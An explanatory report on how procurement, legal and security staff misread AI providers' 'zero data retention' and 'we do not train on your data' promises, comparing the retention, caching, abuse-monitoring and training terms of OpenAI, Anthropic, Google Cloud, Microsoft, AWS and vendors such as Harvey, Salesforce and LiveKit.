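# How buyers misread AI providers' safety and privacy commitments

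## What AI providers promise buyers, and who reads the promises

Companies and public bodies that use artificial intelligence seldom build it themselves. They buy access to a model, either from a provider (the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) or from an AI vendor (a company that sells its own product built on a provider's model). Both kinds of seller make commitments about what they will or will not do, only some of which are legally binding. Many concern the buyer's data, and sellers often state them in short phrases such as "zero data retention" (ZDR) or "we do not train on your data", each of which summarizes several pages of terms.

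Little is known about how well buyers understand the short versions of these promises. No published experiment appears to have tested what procurement or legal staff think "zero data retention" means. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from interviews with officials who buy AI for American local governments, studies of people who use chatbots at work or at home, and experiments on how lawyers and lay people read other contract language.

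### One prompt and its copies

A law firm that wants an AI assistant to help it review contracts might consider Harvey, a product sold to lawyers by a company of the same name. Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs* lists the safeguards the company imposes on its model suppliers, including "Zero data retention", "No human review" and "No training". Similar promises appear outside the legal industry. Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, a page for developers who build on its customer-management software, also advertises zero data retention by outside model providers, and a hospital shopping for an assistant to draft clinical notes could well be promised the same.

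A lawyer at the firm now uploads a lease and asks whether the tenant may sublet. The question is a prompt and the answer is an output. Together with the uploaded file they make up the customer content, which can leave copies at nearly every stop on its way round:

1. Harvey stores the lease. Scott (2026), in *Your Data, Your Control*, a post on the company's site, describes encrypted storage in the customer's own region, where the file stays until a period that the customer chooses runs out.
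2. Search software picks the documents that bear on the question and adds them to the prompt. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, often relies on a database of its own. Illinois ARDC's *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025), a guide from the state's regulator of lawyers, warns that such databases often hold confidential text word for word and for long periods, and that a separate company may run them.
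3. Harvey sends the enlarged prompt to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls on another. A cloud company may stand in between. Harvey names Amazon's and Google's cloud services as the subprocessors (suppliers to the supplier, with access to the customer's data) for its Claude and Gemini models.
4. The model computes an answer. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of copy that can remain on the provider's side afterwards. Abuse monitoring logs help it catch breaches of its rules, and it keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Application state is whatever a feature has to store in order to work, so the amount varies: an audio transcription leaves none, while a stored conversation stays until someone deletes it.
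5. The answer travels back, and the vendor's application displays it and usually saves the exchange. The Illinois ARDC points out that this quite ordinary database often holds the most complete record of all, and that deleted items can sit in backups for weeks or months.
6. Logs build up along the way. Harvey records every access attempt, and its security staff review system activity and metadata but not, by default, customer content. If the assistant calls on an outside tool, the operator of that tool receives data as well and applies its own retention policy.

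Harvey's "zero data retention" promise applies to its model suppliers, which, Scott writes, delete the data as soon as they have delivered the answer. A lease that a law firm uploads stays in Harvey's own storage for as long as the firm has asked. This isn't improper, and it is presumably what the firm wants, since lawyers expect to find their files later. But a partner who takes the phrase to mean that no copy exists anywhere is mistaken. The contrast is sharper at Salesforce, which lists its zero-retention agreements directly beneath an audit trail. As part of that auditing, Tableau, Salesforce's data-analysis arm, logs prompts and responses for customers on one of its plans.

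Buying through a vendor also gives the buyer less control. The Illinois ARDC explains that the provider becomes the vendor's subprocessor, under whatever privacy terms the vendor negotiated, and that the vendor, rather than the lawyer, controls the provider's retention setting.

### What "training", "retention" and "your data" refer to

Training uses data to change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Retention means keeping data after the model has answered. People confuse the two, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) helps distinguish them by describing three layers of memory in a chatbot product: the parameters, which stay fixed during ordinary use; the text available to the model in the current conversation; and outside stores such as logs, profiles and documents. Retention mostly involves the outside stores, where the paper also locates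 many of the privacy risks.

OpenAI's standard terms for API customers treat training and retention separately. Since 1 March 2023 the company has not trained on data that customers send through the API unless they opt in. It still keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. So even with a no-training promise, a buyer may have a month's worth of client leases on the provider's servers. The training promise matters more to a buyer who worries that a model will one day repeat a client's secret to a stranger, and the retention terms matter more to one who worries about a hacker or a court order.

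The phrase "your data" is also ambiguous. Sellers mostly use it to mean customer content, which often excludes metadata (data about use, such as times, account details and volumes). Even under its zero-data-retention arrangements, which have exceptions for legal duties and misuse, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that flag content likely to break its rules. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a six-year retention period for the Activity Feed, a record that has its own retention rules and falls outside those arrangements. OpenAI classes account information, usage statistics, billing details and support requests as "system data", which its storage-region commitments don't cover.

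### Consumer terms, commercial terms and the data processing agreement

The same model can come with different promises depending on how a person signed up. Consumer tools typically allow training on user data unless the user opts out, according to the Illinois ARDC, whereas business tools have training off by default and put that in the contract. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* says that under the company's commercial terms, it does not train on customer content by default, and customers can configure the retention period to some extent.

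The difference has already mattered in court. In *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 case in New York, a criminal defendant claimed privilege over documents he had created with a consumer Claude account, without his lawyers' involvement. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* reports that one of the judge's reasons was that Heppner had accepted a privacy policy that let Anthropic train on user data and disclose it to third parties. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, stresses that the ruling did not address lawyers who use enterprise tools. It also cites *Morgan v. V2X*, in which a Colorado court approved wording that lets parties upload confidential material to an AI tool if a contract bars the provider from training on it, or from retaining or disclosing it beyond what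 the service needs. The exact wording of a provider's commitment can therefore affect whether a law firm may use the tool at all.

Organisations that sign commercial terms normally also sign a data processing agreement (DPA), which governs how a supplier handles personal data for its customer. European law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf, and the DPA records each party's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a DPA for an AI service should contain, including the provider's role, the buyer's approval of subprocessors, a "no-train" clause with a right to audit it, and notice of a breach early enough for the customer to meet its own deadline (72 hours under European rules).

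Buyers can easily open the wrong document. Harvey's *Privacy Center* (2026) explains that the company's public privacy policy covers data it uses for its own business purposes, not the content it processes for customers. Even buyers who read the whole policy closely will learn little about what happens to a lease they upload.

Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a supplier that handles patient records for American hospitals must also sign a business associate agreement. Anthropic offers one only for eligible services, and the agreement does not cover web search, for example.

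### Who reads, and in which document

Several groups of staff read a provider's commitments, each for a different purpose. Procurement staff have to decide whether an offer meets the organisation's requirements. For an off-the-shelf product, Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, suggests a gap analysis between those requirements and the vendor's standard licence. Lawyers need to know which statements bind the seller and what happens if the seller breaks them. Privacy staff have to settle roles, subprocessors and retention periods. Security staff want to know where copies of the data are kept and who can open them, which a no-training clause may not cover even if it satisfies the lawyers.

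The staff who take part in buying AI vary between institutions. EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for technology in higher education, polled its members over three days in May 2025 and received 270 responses. Technology staff took part in buying AI at 94% of respondents' institutions, and cybersecurity and privacy staff at 85%. Respondents mentioned general counsel only in free-text comments. Most respondents (77%) said they review the use of institutional data to train models, and 21% put opaque contract terms among their three biggest difficulties. The poll was quick and its sample informal. It shows that most of these buyers look for a statement about training, but not whether they understand the one they find.

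For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten public-sector practitioners about a form on which AI vendors describe their systems. The ten included a county's chief privacy officer, several city IT managers and only one procurement specialist. The interviewee from a city of about 20,000 people was a finance specialist, so a promise written for a privacy lawyer may well be read by someone in finance.

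AI providers make their promises on sales pages, in help articles, in the main contract, in the DPA and alongside certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on a supplier's controls. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways from the Contracting Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit* reports practising lawyers' observation that the contract alone can consist of three or four interlinked documents, and that deciding which one prevails in a conflict is a legal question.

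Less prominent documents tend to give more detail. Harvey's FAQ states that subprocessors "do not store your data". Its Privacy Center explains that some features do require a subprocessor to retain content, though Harvey leaves them off until an administrator enables them. Harvey's *Extended AI Features* (2026) lists one such feature, Anthropic's model Fable 5, with "No" under zero data retention and "Yes" under human review. Someone who reads only the FAQ would not learn about these exceptions.

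### What counts as a misreading

What the full terms provide, what the provider does, and what the reader believes can all differ. A misreading is a gap between the reader's belief and the full terms. A provider that keeps data its terms require it to delete has breached those terms, but a reader who expected deletion read them correctly. A reader who thinks the terms rule out something they allow has misread them, even if the provider never does it.

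Even specialists can trust a provider's commitments too much. The Illinois guide recommends zero data retention (ZDR) to lawyers and says it means, in part, that information is permanently removed from the provider's servers as soon as the lawyer deletes it from the user interface. OpenAI's ZDR instead keeps customer content out of the abuse logs and turns off certain storage from the start, whether or not anyone presses delete. If the interface belongs to a vendor, pressing delete acts on the vendor's database, on the vendor's schedule. A lawyer who relied on the guide's definition would therefore expect ZDR to remove copies it doesn't affect. A few pages later, the guide makes the opposite mistake, at least for OpenAI, when it tells lawyers that abuse logs containing user content are likely to be kept for a while even under ZDR. It cites Google and Microsoft documentation on these points,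 so part of the problem may be that companies use the term differently.

WeTransfer, a file-sharing company, faced a backlash in July 2025 over new terms that allowed it to use customers' files to "improve performance of machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process". Some users concluded that it could now share or sell their work to AI companies. According to BBC News' *WeTransfer says files not used to train AI after backlash*, the company replied that it used no AI of any kind on the files, and it rewrote the clause. The users overstated what the original clause allowed, but by less than that reply suggests, because the clause did permit some training on their files. The replacement, a licence to use content for "operating, developing, and improving the Service", doesn't mention machine learning, but it doesn't obviously grant the company less. Adobe, Zoom and CapCut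 have gone through similar episodes. In Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025), Kelly Miller, who advises companies on privacy communications, describes wording that was "technically accurate but left people potentially misled or suspicious".

Small studies of ordinary chatbot users have found both errors. Seven of the 21 participants in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), who had used general chatbots for mental health support, believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA covered their conversations, though these rules mostly do not. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some interviewees mistook a chatbot's memory feature, which stores notes separately from the model, for permanent training of the model. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises a survey by Malki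 and colleagues, which found that many users had mistaken expectations about opting out of training and deleting data.

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the workplace. It surveyed 224 people in Europe who use ChatGPT in their jobs. Their knowledge of how the service stores and processes data was low overall, though higher where the employer had a policy on such tools. The survey did not record which ChatGPT plan each person used, which matters because whether OpenAI trains on users' data by default depends on the plan. Professional buyers have more time and more help than any of these people, so their error rates will not be the same, but they might make the same kinds of error, since the Illinois definition came from a regulator writing for lawyers.

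## What zero data retention covers on the day of signing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), an announcement for business customers, says that after processing a request, OpenAI keeps neither eligible API customers' prompts nor the model's responses. A footnote makes one exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse. The company's developer documentation lists quite a few more, and most of them depend on what the customer's own software does, so two companies with the same ZDR agreement can leave very different amounts of data with OpenAI.

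### OpenAI's two stores and three settings

At OpenAI, a control that keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring logs may not keep it out of application state, which includes saved responses. A developer who sends a prompt to the Responses endpoint on default terms may well create a copy in both. (An endpoint is an address that accepts one kind of request, such as generating a response or storing a file.) The saved response lasts at least 30 days. Setting the `store` parameter to false prevents the saved response but not the log copy.

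OpenAI offers two stricter settings to customers it approves, Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR). Both keep prompts and responses out of the logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves every feature working as before. ZDR also treats `store` as false on the Responses and Chat Completions endpoints, which generate text, even when a request sets it to true.

| | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
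|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any API customer | Customers OpenAI approves | Customers OpenAI approves |
| Prompts and responses in abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal or protective reasons | None, apart from rare image and file cases | None, apart from rare image and file cases |
| Saved responses | At least 30 days, unless the developer turns storage off | At least 30 days for ordinary requests, unless the developer turns storage off | None, apart from about 10 minutes for background runs |
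| Uploaded files, saved conversations, batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Prompt caches | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |

ZDR differs from Modified Abuse Monitoring less than the names suggest. Either setting is enough for a buyer that mainly wants to keep its prompts out of the misuse logs. ZDR adds protection against a developer forgetting to switch off saved responses, but OpenAI treats uploaded files the same way under all three settings.

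### What OpenAI can still hold under ZDR

Some of the limits are administrative. A customer must get OpenAI's prior approval, accept further requirements, and take responsibility for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. An administrator then picks a setting for the whole organisation and can override it for any project, including with "None", which switches the controls off. An AI vendor may therefore be truthful in saying that it has ZDR with OpenAI, even if ZDR is off for the project that handles a particular buyer's data.

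The largest exceptions to ZDR are the endpoints that OpenAI marks as ineligible for it. These include the endpoints for files, saved conversations, batch jobs, fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples) and vector stores (searchable indexes of document passages). ZDR customers can still use these endpoints, which store data, generally until the customer deletes it. Data in vector stores stays on OpenAI's servers for 30 days after the customer deletes it, or indefinitely if nobody deletes it.

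Other copies are short-lived. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers called key/value tensors, which OpenAI caches so that later requests opening with the same text run faster. OpenAI encrypts these caches, stores them on the machine that computed them, and deletes them within 24 hours. A developer who requests memory-only caching with GPT-5.5 gets an error. When software submits a long job to run in the background and checks back for the result, OpenAI keeps the response on disk for roughly 10 minutes. It keeps spoken output for an hour so that a conversation can continue.

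Suspected child abuse images are a different sort of exception because a person looks at them. OpenAI scans images and files on arrival, and if its classifier detects possible abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review under every setting. The company says the law requires it to report apparent cases. Classifiers make mistakes, so a children's hospital that sends clinical photographs should know that a reviewer might see one.

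Data can also leave OpenAI when a model calls an outside tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. ZDR does not cover what the tool's operator keeps.

OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs can hold both customer content and metadata that its classifiers derive from that content. The stricter settings exclude only "customer content", so the classifier results seem to stay in the logs, although OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. A law firm might not want a record that its account triggered a classifier on a certain date, even though the record contains no client documents.

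OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular models for a particular customer, on written notice.

If a developer sends a plain text question to the Responses endpoint, waits for the answer and uses no tools, the only content that remains under OpenAI's terms is the encrypted cache, for a day at most. The short promise is close to accurate for that kind of use, so it would also be a misreading to conclude from this list that ZDR is worth very little. But the promise gets less accurate as the software does more, which is what buyers increasingly want.

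### One agent task, piece by piece

Suppose a property company has zero data retention on its own OpenAI account and builds an agent (software that lets a model carry out a task in several steps) to prepare rent reviews. The developer uploads a lease through the files endpoint. The agent needs several minutes, so it runs in the background. It looks up recent rents through a remote tool that a land-data company runs, then saves the conversation so a manager can ask follow-up questions the next week.

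| Piece | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The uploaded lease | OpenAI | Until the property company deletes it, or until an expiry time that the developer has set |
| The response from the background run | OpenAI | About 10 minutes |
| The cached form of the prompt | OpenAI | Up to 24 hours |
| The query to the remote tool | The land-data company | Whatever its own policy provides |
| The saved conversation | OpenAI | Until the property company deletes it |
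| Prompts and responses in the abuse monitoring logs | Nobody | ZDR keeps them out |
| Account, usage and billing data | OpenAI | No period in its data-controls documentation |
| The finished rent review | The property company | Its own schedule |

Everyone here has kept their word. The ZDR setting was on throughout and OpenAI followed its terms, but a month later OpenAI still holds the lease and a conversation that probably quotes from it. The land-data company never signed the ZDR agreement and may not know it exists.

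A different design would leave much less data with OpenAI. The developer could put the lease inside the request instead of uploading it separately, wait for the answer instead of running the request in the background, and keep the conversation in the company's own database, sending the relevant parts again with each new question. OpenAI would then hold the cache for up to a day and no other customer content. The tool's operator would still hold the query it received. This design takes more engineering, and it makes the company responsible for securing and deleting the history, which some companies would do worse than OpenAI.

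In this example, the developer has the most influence over retention but may never have seen the contract. The staff who negotiated it might not know that the files endpoint exists.

### The same promise from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The other large sellers publish similar terms. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* covers the service through which Google sells its Gemini models to businesses. AWS's *Data retention* covers Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud arm sells models from several makers. Microsoft describes equivalent arrangements for Foundry, which offers models from OpenAI and others. The table shows the strictest arrangement each seller described as of autumn 2026, or as of May and June for Microsoft.

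| Seller | How a customer gets it | Prompt caches | Features that need storage | Content that looks like abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approval, then a setting | Up to 24 hours | Still store data, mostly until deletion | Keeps suspected child abuse images |
| Anthropic | Approval for each organisation | In memory until they expire | Still store data, each for its own period | May keep flagged content for up to 2 years |
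| Google Cloud | A list of steps, some of them in code | Up to 24 hours unless the customer turns them off | Still store data, each for its own period | Logs no prompts for exempt customers, but may for some advanced models |
| Microsoft | Approval for modified abuse monitoring | Up to an hour after last use, by default | Still store data, in the customer's own Azure resource | Reviews automatically and stores nothing |
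| AWS (Bedrock) | A setting in each region | No durable storage | Requests to store a response fail | May keep suspected child abuse material |

Providers don't agree on whether a cache counts as retention. Anthropic defines zero data retention (ZDR) as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after it returns the answer. A cache held only in memory fits that definition, and Anthropic lists prompt caching as eligible. But its help article on ZDR lists prompt caching among the features that may override it. Google Cloud lists caching among the things a customer must address to reach zero retention. By default, it holds customer data in memory for up to 24 hours, and on supported models it also writes derived data to disk when memory runs out. A customer can turn off the disk storage alone or all caching. OpenAI keeps caches for up to 24 hours and treats the endpoints that use them as eligible,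 but lists the cache as a limitation. So "zero" can mean no copy in durable storage, no readable copy, or no copy beyond a day, depending on the provider.

Anthropic's arrangement otherwise resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry time the customer has set, batch jobs for 29 days, and data in code-execution containers for up to 30 days. The property company's data would be slightly less protected in one respect, because Anthropic's connector for remote tools is itself outside ZDR. Anthropic would keep data from the agent's lookup under its standard policy, in addition to whatever the land-data company kept.

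Anthropic also says openly that nothing blocks the request when a ZDR customer's software calls an ineligible feature, and it describes using the feature as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement". It is only a choice, though, if the developer knows about the arrangement. Anthropic's system is stricter for customers who handle American health records. It usually rejects their requests for ineligible features with an error that names the feature, a warning ZDR customers don't get.

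The two-year retention period for flagged content is the longest exception in the table. It applies to both inputs and outputs when Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a chat or session. OpenAI's published ZDR terms allow it to keep flagged text only if it gives the customer written notice in advance. This difference could matter more than any other in the comparison to a buyer whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as a security firm that analyses malicious software.

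Anthropic's ZDR is also narrow in scope. It covers the API and some tools that run on an API key, but not Claude for Excel or the chat applications that Anthropic sells to teams and enterprises. A firm's developers may therefore work under ZDR while its lawyers, who use Claude Enterprise, do not. An organisation that opens a second API account has to ask for ZDR again. Anthropic's most capable models are also outside ZDR by default, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains.

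Google Cloud customers have to take steps themselves to get zero data retention. Besides dealing with caches, their developers must set `store` to false in requests to the Interactions API, because the default is true. They must also avoid certain features whose storage cannot be switched off. When a model uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the resulting queries for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. When a model uses Google Maps in the same way, Google keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. It also keeps session data from the Deep Research agent for seven days, unless the customer deletes the session sooner. Google recommends a separate version of web search to customers who need zero retention.

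Google may log prompts for abuse monitoring only if the customer is on its standard cloud terms. In September 2025, Google Cloud also exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts and let others request an opt-out through a form. According to Google Cloud's July 2025 abuse monitoring page, the retention period was up to 30 days. That may have changed, so a buyer who needs the number should get it in writing.

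Microsoft's main document on data handling in Foundry doesn't use the phrase "zero data retention". By default, when automated checks find signs of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review and store some of it for human reviewers. The document doesn't specify how long Microsoft keeps this data, but a reply on the company's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), gives a period of up to 30 days. For customers with modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft turns off both the storage and the human review, but automated checks still run as each prompt arrives. Microsoft offers this option only to customers who are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme.

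Another Microsoft Q&A reply on the same forum describes modified abuse monitoring as the way to get ZDR on Azure. This is correct for the abuse-monitoring store but omits other stored data. According to Microsoft's guide, its version of the Responses API keeps response data for 30 days by default, and uploaded files remain until the customer deletes them. OpenAI calls this arrangement Modified Abuse Monitoring and sells it as a separate setting from ZDR. A buyer who moves from OpenAI to Azure and asks for "the same ZDR as before" could therefore lose the automatic block on saved responses without noticing. The stored data does sit in the customer's own Azure resource, and the customer can usually encrypt it with its own key. The cache figure in the table also comes from a Microsoft Q&A reply, so it carries less weight than a contract term.

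Bedrock's `none` mode comes closest to doing what its name suggests. In this mode, AWS writes no request or response data to durable storage and shares none with the model's maker. It rejects requests to store a response, doesn't offer background runs, and blocks any model that requires retention. The property company's agent would fail at the background step, and the developer would find out that day. Administrators can also write a rule that stops anyone in the organisation from choosing another mode.

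On Amazon Bedrock, the retention setting applies to one region at a time, and a region that nobody has configured uses each model's default. AWS warns that setting `store` to false does not guarantee zero retention, because with some models, data is kept for safety review and the customer cannot retrieve it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if its classifiers flag traffic, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models, unless an eligible customer obtains full ZDR. A developer who looks for the stored response and finds nothing could reasonably but wrongly report that no data was kept.

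Buyers can check some of this themselves. On Azure, the `ContentLogging` attribute appears as "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off, and doesn't appear at all when storage is on. Anthropic shows the retention period in the account's privacy settings. On AWS, a short command returns the current mode, and Google has a similar command for caches. These checks are worth ten minutes of a security reviewer's time before signing, but each one confirms only a setting, not what data is stored. A folder of leases that a developer uploaded in March may still be stored even if `ContentLogging` is "false".

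### Whose retention is zero

All of these terms describe what one company does with the data it receives, so the buyer has to know which company that is. The product names don't make this easy. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data under its own retention policy. On Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude on AWS, Amazon processes the data under Amazon's policy. Google Cloud sells an "Anthropic managed" and a "Google managed" version of Claude, and in each the named company processes the data under its own policy. A ZDR agreement with Anthropic can cover Claude Platform on AWS and the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud, but it does not extend to Bedrock or the Google-managed version.

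The gap is wider when an AI vendor sells a finished product. Salesforce's training course on its Trust Layer follows a customer-service prompt as it leaves what the company calls its trust boundary and goes to OpenAI for a reply. *Einstein Trust Layer*, a guide from Flosum, a seller of Salesforce management tools, quotes the course's definition of zero data retention, which says that prompts and responses are not "stored outside of Salesforce". That definition does not rule out storage inside Salesforce.

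The audit trail inside Salesforce stores a lot of data. Salesforce's developer documentation (2024) describes one table that captures each request, another that stores the responses, and a third that holds the generated text in detail. Flosum adds that the trail includes the model's original unfiltered answer and that the saved data can contain personal, health and card details. It advises customers to give the trail its own retention policy and an owner. It also reports that Salesforce's help pages warn that using agents may still lead to stored data even when the provider retains nothing.

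There are decent reasons for this arrangement: a bank that lets software write to its customers will want a record of what it wrote, and Salesforce moderates content itself because the provider keeps nothing to inspect for misuse. Still, a buyer who wanted fewer copies of its customers' details has in effect moved a copy from OpenAI to Salesforce, which may keep it longer than OpenAI's default 30 days.

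Salesforce's promise also goes further than its provider's published terms. OpenAI's standard ZDR allows day-long caches and the retention of suspected abuse images, and both mean that data is stored outside Salesforce. Salesforce may have negotiated stricter terms. If not, it has summarized OpenAI's promise and left out the exceptions. The zero-retention agreements matter more for agents than for Salesforce's other AI features, because Salesforce currently disables data masking for agents. Masking replaces names and card numbers with placeholders before a prompt leaves Salesforce, so without it the provider receives the real ones.

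LiveKit supplies infrastructure for voice agents to customers who build products and sell them to others. In *How we handle Zero Data Retention (ZDR) in LiveKit*, Blumenfeld (2026) defines ZDR unusually broadly, ruling out retention, logging, training and aggregation, and writes that this standard has to hold across the whole platform. LiveKit obtains the necessary commitments from every model provider it offers and applies them by default on every plan. Customers have nothing to configure, so there is no risk that they will forget to set a parameter.

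The same post describes three features that store data. A debugging tool keeps transcripts and audio for 30 days. Voice cloning keeps a sample of the speaker's voice until 12 months after its last use, or until the customer deletes the clone. A recording feature saves sessions to the customer's own cloud storage. Blumenfeld argues that storage is the purpose of these features and that the customer chose to turn them on. That is fair for LiveKit's direct customer. But if a clinic buys an appointment-booking agent from a company that built it on LiveKit, the builder made the choice, and neither the clinic nor the patient on the phone can tell from the term ZDR whether anyone is keeping the recording.

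Blumenfeld opens with a question that buyers' security teams typically ask: "Is every model provider in your stack zero data retention?" The builder of the booking agent could truthfully answer yes while 30 days of patients' calls sat in the debugging tool, because the question covers only model providers. The clinic would learn more by asking which companies, including the builder, will still hold a recording or transcript the day after a call, and when each will delete it.

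## What "we do not train on your data" covers

A clinic that knows which companies hold its patients' recordings may still want to know whether any of them can train a model on those recordings. OpenAI makes the usual promise on its enterprise privacy page: "We do not train our models on your data by default". Shortening this to "we do not train on your data" omits that the promise covers only OpenAI's own models and that a customer can change the default, in some products with one click.

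### Which company "we" is

An AI vendor can truthfully tell a buyer that its model provider does not train on customer content, and then train its own models on that content. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, reserved the right in its December 2024 terms to train its AI features on customers' inputs and outputs after removing identifying details and combining the content with other data. The buyer won't learn this from the provider's documents. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, for example, does not cover apps that other companies build on Claude, and refers users of those apps to those companies' own policies.

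Affiliates are a smaller worry. OpenAI signs its data processing agreement for itself and its affiliates. Its main contract lets affiliates see customer content only if they need to and have accepted equally strict confidentiality duties. An affiliate that trained a model on a client's lease would probably breach those duties, even though the training clause names only OpenAI.

Outside apps are a bigger exception. The operator of a third-party ChatGPT app or any other outside tool handles the content it receives under its own terms. In its *Service terms*, OpenAI accepts no responsibility for that content. The same document excludes OpenAI Academy, a free learning site, from the business contract, even when an employee signs in with a company account.

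A company that builds an app for ChatGPT faces the reverse problem. OpenAI's terms with each user govern the data the app sends into that user's conversations, and those terms may allow OpenAI to use the data to improve its services. A property-data company could have a no-training clause in its own contract, and OpenAI could still train on the rent figures its app sends into a consumer's chat.

### What counts as training

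A model's parameters change during pre-training, when it learns from a large body of text, and during later fine-tuning. A provider could also use a client's lease to measure how well a model answers questions (evaluation), which does not change its parameters, or to train a separate model, such as a classifier that detects abuse. "Service improvement" could mean any of these uses.

Lawyers who draft these contracts are wary of the vaguer words. *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Venable, warns that permission to "improve," "build," or "enhance" a service can authorise training. Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models*, from the same month, lists the purposes for which vendors seek data, including new products and pooled datasets for benchmarking as well as training and fine-tuning.

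The large providers' business contracts ban different things. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement prohibits it from using customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Google Cloud's terms bar it from training or fine-tuning any AI model on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction.

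| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a shared model on prompts, files and outputs | Barred | Barred unless the customer explicitly agrees | Barred without permission or instruction |
| Fine-tuning a model for that customer alone | Allowed at the customer's request | Allowed at the customer's request | Allowed at the customer's request |
| Measuring a model's quality with customer content | Training clause silent | Barred as a way to develop or improve the service, unless the customer agrees | Training clause silent |
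| Training a classifier that detects abuse | Barred on a plain reading | Unclear | Barred on a plain reading |
| Using feedback | Allowed | Allowed without restriction | Allowed without restriction |
| Improving the service with metadata | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Google does this |

OpenAI's clause is the broadest because it also covers evaluation and product development, which can both happen without changing a model. But the same clause lets OpenAI use customer content to "prevent abuse". A classifier trained on customers' prompts would both prevent abuse and improve the service, so one part of the clause suggests OpenAI may train it and the other suggests it may not. An earlier version of the contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, was worded more strictly. It had no exception for customers who agree to such uses, and its list of permitted uses did not mention preventing abuse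 as a separate purpose.

Anthropic's ban on training covers "models" of every kind, so on a plain reading it includes classifiers. It doesn't mention evaluation, but a customer could still object to evaluation under the confidentiality clause, which lets Anthropic use confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Testing next year's model on a client's leases is hard to describe as either. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in a published case, and a buyer who cares about evaluation should have the contract mention it explicitly.

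Customers sometimes ask a provider to train a model on their data. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, fine-tuning a model solely for the customer's own use does not break the ban on training on customer data. A hospital can therefore pay for a model fine-tuned on its discharge letters without the provider breaking its no-training promise.

### What "your data" leaves out

The main exception is feedback. Suppose an associate at a law firm uses Claude under the firm's business plan, gets a poor answer about a lease, and clicks the thumbs-down button. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic's help article for business customers, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user and the firm, and it may train its models on the conversation. Anthropic excludes documents that Claude fetched from a connected store such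 as Google Drive, unless someone copied their text into the chat.

The contract is less clear than the help article. It lets Anthropic use "feedback regarding the Services" but doesn't specify that feedback includes the rated conversation. A lawyer could argue that the conversation is still customer content, which Anthropic may not train on. The contract has no general exception to that ban for customers who agree. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can avoid the issue by switching off the "Rate chats" setting.

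At Anthropic, members of an organisation can share conversations through feedback unless an owner stops them, but on OpenAI's API this sharing is off by default. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that the feedback button in the Playground, a page where developers try out prompts, doesn't share conversations until an account owner enables it. After that, a member who reports a bad answer can share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

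Account owners can also opt in to much wider sharing. OpenAI offers some API customers up to a million free tokens (short pieces of text) a day on its larger models, and up to ten million on smaller ones, in return for their inputs and outputs. It uses the shared data to measure model quality and to inform future evaluation and training. The offer is tempting for a small AI vendor watching its costs. OpenAI requires the vendor to confirm that it has the necessary permissions and asks it to leave out confidential material, but the vendor's customers cannot see whether it has opted in. They can ask whether the vendor's account has zero data retention, because OpenAI doesn't let those accounts opt in. Anthropic's equivalent, Development Partner Mode, allows the company to train on what the customer submits.

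These promises generally don't cover metadata. In its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) separated "Usage Data", such as the volume of a customer's requests, from customer content, and the training ban applied only to customer content. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Google Cloud as saying it evaluates "Service Data" to improve its products. Most buyers are unlikely to mind, but a company negotiating a merger might not want anyone to study when its lawyers' usage suddenly rose.

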